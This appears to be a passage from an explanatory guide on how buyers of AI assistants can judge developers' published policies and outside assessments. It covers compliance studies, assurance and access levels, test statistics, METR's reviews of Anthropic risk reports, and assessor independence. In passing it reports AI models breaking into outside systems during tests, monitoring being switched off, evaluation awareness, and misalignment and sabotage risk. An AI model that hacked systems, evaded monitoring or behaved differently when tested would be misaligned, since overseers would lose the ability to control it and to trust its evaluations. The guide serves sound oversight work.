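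A more serious dispute began in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, several states wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company might have violated consumer-protection and other laws. The letter quoted accounts that somebody had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with evaluation data. Some of this came from people familiar with OpenAI's training practices, and customers could not have learned it from a published policy.

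At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 15 November the office sued the company. According to its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court may reject these allegations.

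OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. The motive matters less to a relying party than the content, because a public call for tougher law is another policy statement and takes little effort to make.

### How far conduct departs from the text

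Lawsuits concern single companies and take years. Several studies have compared what companies published with what they did, or at least with what they could show they did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

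A zero meant that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would also have scored zero. Some signatories barely develop models and had few weights to protect. The study shows that, more than a year after most of the promises, the public often couldn't tell whether companies had kept them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the commitments, which did not specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and did not assign anyone to collect it.

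Disclosure has not improved much since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall reflects new indicators and newly added companies, but some developers also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

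A developer can also score well overall without disclosing what a particular buyer needs to know. Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, as well as some that OpenAI did not. One of the two it missed covers the policy on data retention and deletion, which the clinic most wants to know about.

Neither study tested a model. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer's model follows the developer's own specification, with another copy of that model as the judge. This is a lenient test, since a company's own judge ought to share its interpretation of the rules. The researchers turned 118 statements from three developers' documents into 2,360 test prompts. Anthropic's model complied in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. The Google figure deserves less weight because it relies on rules written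 for an older system called Sparrow, and Chan notes it is unclear whether they still apply to the company's models.

Some of the failures came from the wording of OpenAI's specification, which required the model to prevent imminent harm but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. Judges marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although the clinic might prefer a model that does.

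OpenAI has since published its own test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It used 596 prompts covering all the text-only parts of the Model Spec, and one of OpenAI's models graded the responses. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The prompts were simple, everyday ones rather than attempts to trick the model, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

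Rhodes and Singer tested each rule with four prompts, ranging from a direct request to adversarial pressure. On the hard constraints in OpenAI's specification, GPT-4o broke the rule in 58 of 160 answers, or 36%, and broke 71% of the constraints at least once. Both figures come from the same answers, so a reader who sees either one should check whether it counts answers or rules. On the hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution, Claude Haiku broke the rule in none of 88 answers and Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87.

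That comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because all the models Rhodes and Singer compared, including those from unrelated companies, scored better on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's. The two Claude models failed about 19% of the time on OpenAI's hard constraints, still roughly half GPT-4o's rate. GPT-4o's age explains only part of the gap, since the newer GPT-5.5 still failed 32% of the time on a matched set of prompts, compared with 42% for GPT-4o.

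The main judge was a Claude model, so Rhodes and Singer had models from Google and OpenAI rescore a sample. GPT-4o's failure rate on hard constraints was 35% under the Claude judge, and 22.5% and 42.5% under the other two. The ranking of the models barely changed, so it is more dependable than any single percentage. The method also inflates violations because it tends to drop qualifiers from rules, and both researchers work for a company in the AI business.

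Aithos Foundation tested AI agents in simulated businesses where the deployer's instructions called for something the usage policy of the model's maker forbids. In one case, an executive told the assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it was an AI. Across sixteen models, the share of runs in which the model did the forbidden act ranged from 2% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 79% (Grok 4.3). These are raw scores from AI judges. Most of the policies set rules for the customer, so a model that followed the instructions did not necessarily break a promise by its maker.

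When Aithos Foundation added instructions to follow EU law, with the relevant text and examples of breaches, average legal compliance rose only from 31% to 44%. The best model reached about 70%. Each model had received contradictory orders, so this does not show that agents break the law unprompted. But if the clinic's seller writes "we instruct our assistant to comply with all applicable law", that is weak evidence that the assistant will comply, even if it accurately describes the prompt.

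### When the author changes the text

A company can also depart from a promise by rewriting it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause if its safeguards didn't keep up with its models' capabilities. Chan says the policy probably prompted other developers to publish similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

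Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning a safeguard as the AI race intensified. In November the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, and the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

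Anthropic's argument about competitors may be correct, but it already had competitors when it promised to pause, and such a promise matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anyone who had relied on the promise, such as an insurer setting a premium, lost its protection just as that protection was becoming more valuable. Announcing the change was still much better than leaving the promise in the policy and quietly ignoring it, because readers could at least adjust.

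SB 53 would not have prevented the change. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it can still weaken its promises. Tests of adherence can also miss this kind of failure, because once the text changes, the tester measures conduct against the new version. A company could score 100% both before and after removing its most important commitment. The relying party has to keep the old version, compare the two and decide whether it would have accepted the new one at the start. The clinic therefore needs to save a dated copy of every policy on the day it signs.

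A published policy also gives an assessor something to test. Ahmed and colleagues could find that models broke OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules only because both companies had published specific rules. A developer that publishes nothing cannot fail such a test, so a mediocre score against a detailed specification may be a better sign than no score.

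## Reading an assessor's report

Suppose the seller answers the clinic's questions about its policies by sending a report in which an outside firm says it "found no serious problems" with the assistant. An assessor could write that after a month inside the company or after an afternoon on its public website. The clinic's manager should therefore read the pages on scope and method before the conclusion.

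### Questions for any report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, published a good example of such pages in September 2026. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could carry out AI research and development. The table lists questions a reader can ask about any assessment, with the answers for METR's.

| Question | Answer for Claude Mythos 5.1 |
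|---|---|
| Did the assessor examine a model, a system or an organisation? | One model's capabilities in AI research and development |
| Which version? | Mythos 5.1, before release |
| With what access? | An API (a connection for sending the model requests) that showed the model's reasoning; a questionnaire; an interview with one Anthropic employee |
| For how long? | Ten business days of API access |
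| By whose methods? | Mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, plus a small number of tests that METR ran |
| What could the company withhold or change? | Anthropic could review and edit the text; METR signed off on the final version |

Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, and METR's own tests supplemented it. Someone who read only the word "independent" would probably have assumed that most of it came from METR.

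Readers can easily mistake what an assessor examined, and the mistake can be serious. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when a reader treats a finding about one component as if it covered the whole system or company. Anthropic, for example, runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. An assessor who tested only the public product would have missed this gap and could have correctly reported that the filters worked.

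The clinic could make the same mistake by treating a report on the model as a report on the assistant. At a minimum, the report should identify the model version and the seller's configuration. If it names only the product, the clinic can't tell whether the assessor tested the configuration it is about to buy.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some things confidential, so the question about withheld material needs a precise answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March, is a good example. It states that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers then know whether a redaction matters, even if they can't see what was removed. If the seller's report contains no such statement, the clinic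 should ask whether the seller could remove findings and whether the assessor was free to disclose that it had.

### Confirming, testing and certifying

Assessors do at least three different jobs under similar names. They may confirm a test the developer ran, run their own test, or certify that the company follows a management process.

Confirmation means checking the developer's data, calculations and reasoning. It can expose mistakes that a fresh test of the model would not. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research and found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing response as negative. METR also objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

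An assessor confirming a developer's findings usually starts from the material the developer chose to examine, and so can miss what the developer missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed only while assembling material for METR, and that the set contained a fourth incident. Even a careful recheck of the original 141,000 transcripts would have confirmed three incidents and missed the fourth.

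Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar or worse severity. This is a much stronger result than the first, although it depends on one Anthropic model recognising misconduct by others.

An independent assessor chooses the questions, but that does not help much when they are too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR concluded that the tasks could not put an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on background trends and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. If the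 seller shows the clinic a perfect score, the clinic should ask whether any comparable assistant has failed the same test.

Certifying a process gives less direct evidence of how the model behaves. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI work. A certification body checks that the organisation has such a system and follows it. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and the organisation decides which risks are acceptable. A seller could therefore hold a valid certificate while its assistant got one drug dose in fifty wrong, as long as the seller had identified, assessed and dealt with that risk according to its own procedures.

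The certificate may also cover only part of the organisation, such as one office or one product line. The clinic can ask for the certificate's scope and for the "statement of applicability", in which the organisation lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out the others.

SOC 2 reports are more detailed and are good evidence for some claims. An accountant examines a company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

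A Type 2 report that covers confidentiality or privacy would help the clinic check the seller's promise to delete patient data, because the accountant will usually have tested samples of the relevant records. The clinic should read the list of exceptions, which can contain failures even when the overall opinion is favourable. It should also check which companies the report "carves out". If the model's developer is one of them, the accountant did not test what happens to patients' messages on the developer's servers.

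None of this bears much on dosing errors, because a company with excellent access controls and tidy records can still run a model that gives bad advice. Testing the advice, in turn, would not reveal that former employees could still read the messages. The clinic therefore needs a process report to check claims about process and a test to answer its questions about behaviour.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

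A reader with all these details still has to decide how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. At the lower levels, the assessor relies more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. As the level rises, the assessor assumes less and examines more of the organisation.

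| Level | What the assessor sees | What the assessor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, with information from the company | Much of what the company states | Peak of current practice; recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company states | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
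| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions, though serious deception may remain possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | No longer the company's honesty on any point that matters | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 is the lowest assurance level, although it is described as the "peak of current practice". Most outside assessments at the time used only public information, so they did not reach it. An assessor at AAL-1 might do excellent work on the system it received but have no way to check whether the company had shown it everything relevant.

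AAL-2 reduces this dependence. Suppose a developer states that no single employee can switch off its monitoring. At AAL-1, an assessor might have to accept the statement or a diagram illustrating it. At AAL-2, the assessor has more access and could interview engineers separately, read the permission settings and look for occasions when someone did switch the monitoring off. The developer could still hide a second set of systems, but it would have to keep its account consistent across people and records the assessor chose.

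Ruling out deception completely is much harder, because the assessor would have to show that nothing important was missing. This is the same completeness problem as with the agent's email log, but for a whole company. The assessor would need to know that the model it tested was the one in use, that no undisclosed model was running elsewhere, and that the records covered all relevant activity. It would also have to establish this without exposing secrets worth billions of dollars.

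Some tools can examine data or models without revealing them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) judge that these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate. Secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer), for instance, still required all parties to be online at the same time. The number of qualified auditors would also have to grow quickly without a fall in quality. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding research and running pilots with the leading companies before anyone relies on AAL-3 or AAL-4.

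An assessor should state the assurance level it reached, and a reader should be suspicious of a conclusion that needs a higher one. At AAL-1, for example, an assessor can reasonably report that it saw no evidence that the company concealed incidents, but not that the company concealed none.

### How much access the assessor had

Charnock and colleagues offer a separate scale for tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. Its labels, AL1 to AL3, describe the assessor's access to the model combined with the information the assessor received about it. They are easily mistaken for assurance levels, but they don't indicate how far to trust the result. Charnock and colleagues treat the time available as a further aspect.

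| Access level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: limited access to internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

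Limited access mainly causes false negatives, where the assessor misses a dangerous capability. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, an assessor with only the public version can't easily tell whether it would be able to help if it didn't refuse. Testing a version without the refusals would help answer that. Training the model further may also reveal an ability that ordinary requests would not. More access and time can reduce false alarms as well, because the assessor can repeat a surprising result and check whether a faulty test produced it.

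Assessors often lack time. Charnock and colleagues report that two assessors, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other evaluations have lasted more than 20 business days. In a week, an assessor can run tests it has already built, but it would struggle to design new ones for an unfamiliar model or to fix and rerun any that broke.

An assessment can reach a higher level on one aspect than on another, which a single label would hide. For Mythos 5.1, METR had only black-box access to the model but received a good deal of information about it, so the work falls somewhere between AL1 and AL2.

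The way the labels correspond to EU rules could also mislead a buyer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues believe these terms correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If so, a developer could truthfully advertise that its evaluators had "best practice" access when they had the lowest of the three levels.

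Companies have some good reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who sees output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design, and one who learns how the safety filters fail has information an attacker would want. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, reading rooms, confidentiality agreements and records of who opened which file. Supervising this access takes staff time, which may be scarce just before a release.

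### Why access is not evidence

A good assessment requires generous access, but having access does not show that the assessment was good. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure useful results now that key AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. An assessor might spend months inside a company but examine the wrong systems, run tests that the company could hardly fail, or be unable to publish an important finding.

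Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who works at METR, would rather have outside investigators work as scientists do, developing their own hypotheses about risk and looking for evidence on each, and then publish as much of that evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could form their own view of the hard judgement calls.

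Publishing the evidence and methods behind an assessment also lets people judge the assessor. If a report contains only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one. If it also shows the evidence and methods, other researchers can point out weak tests or overstated conclusions, so a company gains less by hiring a lenient evaluator.

Confidentiality limits how far readers can check an assessor's report, as a case from November 2026 shows. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could accelerate other AI developers. That reason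 is plausible, and publishing such details could itself increase risk. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to accept METR's interpretation where another expert might have disagreed.

METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A large insurer might be able to negotiate the same access before it writes a policy. The clinic probably can't get the developer's secrets, but it can reasonably ask its seller for the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

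### What a clean test result proves

An assessor with proper access might test the right version of an assistant on 1,000 patient messages, find no dangerous replies and publish everything. The result would be reassuring, but the assistant could still have a surprising number of failures.

Let p be the share of messages on which the assistant fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that reasonably fits a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

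- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 1,000 clean trials it is 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
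| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The bound means that an assistant with a failure rate of 0.3% would still pass a test of 1,000 messages about one time in twenty. It isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. If the clinic handles 50,000 messages a year, the test can't rule out 150 of the replies being dangerous. The clinic might accept this if a doctor reads every reply, but probably not if the assistant sends replies without review.

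One failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.47% for 1,000 trials. The seller may then fix the fault and ask the assessor to rerun the same 1,000 messages. A clean second run does not restore the 0.3% bound. The assessor needs new messages, because the seller now knows the test and may have fixed only the system's response to the message that failed.

The formula also requires independent trials. Claude Haiku's 88 clean answers in the tests by Rhodes and Singer would give a bound of 3.4% if they were independent, but they came from four prompts for each of 22 constraints. If the model tends to handle all four prompts on a constraint the same way, the test provides much less information than 88 independent trials would. In the extreme case, it provides only as much as 22 independent trials, and the bound rises to nearly 14%. A report that cites 10,000 trials should therefore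 state how many different situations they covered.

Deeper access can sometimes reduce the number of trials an assessor needs. If the assessor can see the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, it can directly calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer. With only the text, it might have to sample tens of thousands of replies before seeing that answer once. Seeing the probabilities helps less with a failure such as "dangerous advice", which can take countless forms.

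### Why real use can break the bound

Even the correct number applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose 2% of the clinic's real messages ask about children's doses and the assistant gets a fifth of those wrong. Those errors alone give it an overall failure rate of 0.4%, which is above the bound. If the assessor's 1,000 test messages were all about adults, the assessor might find no failures, and testing a million more messages about adults would not reveal the problem.

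Assessors can reduce this risk by drawing test messages at random from real use, with patients' permission and their names removed. They can also test rare but dangerous topics separately and report a result for each. If only 20 of the 1,000 messages concerned children, finding no failures among those 20 gives an upper bound of roughly 14% on the failure rate for children, whatever the overall figure. Some users deliberately try to make the assistant fail. They search for inputs that cause failures, so the failure rate on ordinary messages is a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

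The other difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If it affects the result, the trials measure how the model behaves when tested, and more trials of the same kind only measure that more precisely. The formula does not account for this. An assessor can make tests more realistic, compare them with records of real use, or look for signs in the model's reasoning that it may have recognised the test. The absence of such signs does not prove that the model failed to recognise it.

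Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This is a reason to give extra weight to evidence from ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it based its confidence partly on the fact that the public had already been using the model for weeks. Such evidence is also limited, since some failures are rare and others may go unnoticed.

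### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Most of these questions apply to METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. Anthropic had assessed the risk that misalignment, meaning conduct or aims that a model's developer did not intend, would lead to catastrophe. According to The Next Web, the company rated this risk "low" for its models as of 15 July, up from "very low" in February. The July models included Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

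Anthropic's case had eight numbered claims of different kinds. It claimed, for example, that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. A reader could therefore accept the overall rating while rejecting some of the arguments for it.

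METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. It is therefore confirmation, in the sense of checking the developer's evidence and reasoning, rather than an independent test of the models. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". They began it before Anthropic gave a METR team the employee-like access described in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026).

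Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because they trusted the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. It would therefore be unwise to treat their agreement as approval of the safeguards or the training.

The grounds for an assessor's conclusion matter to anyone who wants to use it for another purpose. For example, nothing in METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards, which found the risk low, would support an insurer in assuming that METR would probably find the risk low for the next model too. If the risk is low mainly because the current model's capabilities are limited, a more capable model weakens the argument even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard in place.

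Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. The doubt about detection is especially damaging because, if the methods would have rated the risk "low" whether it was low or high, the rating is hardly evidence. In that case, METR's agreement adds information mainly because METR had a separate reason for it.

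The internal version also contained examples, left out of the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an outsider who carefully read everything published would therefore have formed too favourable a view, and could not have corrected it without seeing the examples. Outsiders can infer from the review that they should rate the monitoring lower, but not how much lower.

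This also shows how narrow a redaction statement can be. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to comments during the company's pre-publication review, but changed none of its conclusions. The statement that nothing was redacted covers only METR's review. It doesn't show that all the important evidence was public, because the examples were missing from the public version of Anthropic's own report.

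METR had also judged the conclusion separately from the evidence in its review of the February report, the one with the miscounted survey response. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of information that appeared later, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Quoting METR's agreement as support for Anthropic's analysis would therefore misrepresent the review.

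More access later led to a more specific disagreement. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the evaluators had a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. They again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low, so a regulator who read only the overall rating would have missed the finding most relevant to what Anthropic should do next.

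## Checking whether an assessor is independent

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that Anthropic does not control METR's conclusions. METR also published two versions of its review of the February risk report. The first reviewed the text as METR originally received it, and the second anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR recommended the first to readers. Few assessors have a public record like this. The clinic's manager has probably never heard of the firm whose report the seller sent, and must judge its independence some other way.

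A favourable report is stronger evidence when the assessor is independent. Suppose 50 of the 100 assistants on the market have a serious flaw and the other 50 are sound. An independent assessor passes 45 of the sound assistants and 15 of the flawed ones, so an assistant that passes has a 75% chance of being sound. An assessor that wants to please its clients passes 48 of the sound assistants and 40 of the flawed ones, so an assistant that passes has only about a 55% chance of being sound, compared with 50% for one picked at random.

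An assessor's wish to please makes its failing verdicts only slightly less reliable, and affects them much less than its passing ones. About 88% of the assistants that the independent assessor fails are flawed, compared with 83% for the assessor who wants to please. A reader can therefore trust criticism from a closely tied assessor almost as much as criticism from an independent one, but should give its praise much less weight.

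### Six things to check

Checking whether an assessor is independent requires specifying whom the assessor should be independent of and in what respect. The table splits independence into six questions that the clinic could send to the assessor or the seller.

| Part of independence | Question to ask | Disclosure that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and governance | Does the assessed company or a competitor own part of the assessor, choose its directors or do other business with it? | A list of owners, directors and contracts with AI companies |
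| Staff ties | Has anyone on the team recently worked for the company, discussed a job there, or got a close relative with a stake in it? | A dated statement covering past work, present holdings and job talks |
| Choice of methods | Who chose the tests, and could the assessor add one that the company didn't want? | The agreed scope and a list of requests that the company refused |
| Control over publication | Could the company remove, delay or veto any of the report? | The contract clause, and a statement of whether any removal affected the conclusions |
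| Future access | Could the company end the work, or refuse the next round, because of an unwelcome finding? | The length of the agreement and the grounds for ending it |
| Protection from retaliation | What could the company do to an assessor who publishes bad news? | A promise not to sue, and funding that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill |

The staff statement doesn't have to include names. A sentence like "One of our five testers left the company eight months ago" gives the clinic the information it needs.

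To check whether an assessor chose its methods independently, a list of the requests the company refused is more useful than the assessment's scope, because any scope can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know the alternatives. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, promises such a list in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It may ask OpenAI for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

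Friendships are harder to disclose usefully, because readers have no way to measure them. METR has stated that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this statement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them. Readers can at least check that METR has published findings those companies would dislike, which it has.

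Gyges's objection about authority is more serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. A bank supervisor's powers come from the law, so the bank can't dismiss the supervisor. Anthropic, however, could revoke any authority METR has over it. This would matter even if every evaluator were impartial, because the company could end the work before they found anything.

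Assessors who test a public product for dangerous behaviour without the company's permission may break its terms of service, and the company could close their accounts or sue. Without legal protections, a company may find it easiest to stop the assessors who have the fewest ties to it. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for such protections.

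### AEF-1 and the September letter

Assessors have also tried to standardise these disclosures themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, including METR. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist for assessors to complete. METR and Transluce have both used the standard.

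Two of its clauses deal directly with independence. Section 2.2 requires that the system provider (the company under assessment) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." More specific items follow, including equity stakes and whether staff also work for the company or its direct competitors.

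Section 2.2 is stricter than section 2.4. An assessor that the company controls fails section 2.2 whatever it discloses, but an assessor with a serious conflict of interest can comply with section 2.4 by listing it. The clinic can therefore use a completed checklist to see where to look, but it still has to decide whether what it finds is acceptable.

In September 2026, after several chief executives had called for embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

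- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and offer no reward that depends on their findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to share where they disagree with one another and with its employees.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies may redact only through a time-limited process that protects intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
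- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have some protection from lawsuits, and funding that would survive bad news.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They can also speak candidly and one-on-one with relevant staff.

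The letter goes beyond the two AEF-1 clauses by ruling out certain relationships altogether. Anthropic, for example, has named the consulting company Accenture as one of its evaluators. To apply the first condition, a reader would need to know what other business Accenture does with Anthropic, because a large contract would disqualify Accenture even if it disclosed every detail.

The letter is not binding, and several of its signatories run organisations that hope to do this work. Their interest is fairly harmless on most points, since stricter independence rules would also restrict them. The second condition deserves more caution, because requiring every company to embed several evaluators would create more work for evaluators.

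### Five objections to AEF-1

In late November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questioned how independent the Forum's members are. For instance, a METR board member had previously advised Transluce, and the chief executive of another organisation, Guidelight, had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman read it, was not reassured, and made five objections in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), published on 3 December.

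The first gap is in the employment question, which is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors." Someone who left the provider last month, or is considering a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals address this with a look-back period, which is 48 months at *PNAS*.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
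- A contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others, had recently left OpenAI, and the checklist did not show it.
- A researcher consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

The objection is right about the wording of the item. The general clause is broader and would cover a pending job offer, which is plainly a potential conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report for the job talks, so readers could learn of them there, although the checklist item did not cover them. The former OpenAI employee is a better example of the gap, because the checklist omitted that tie.

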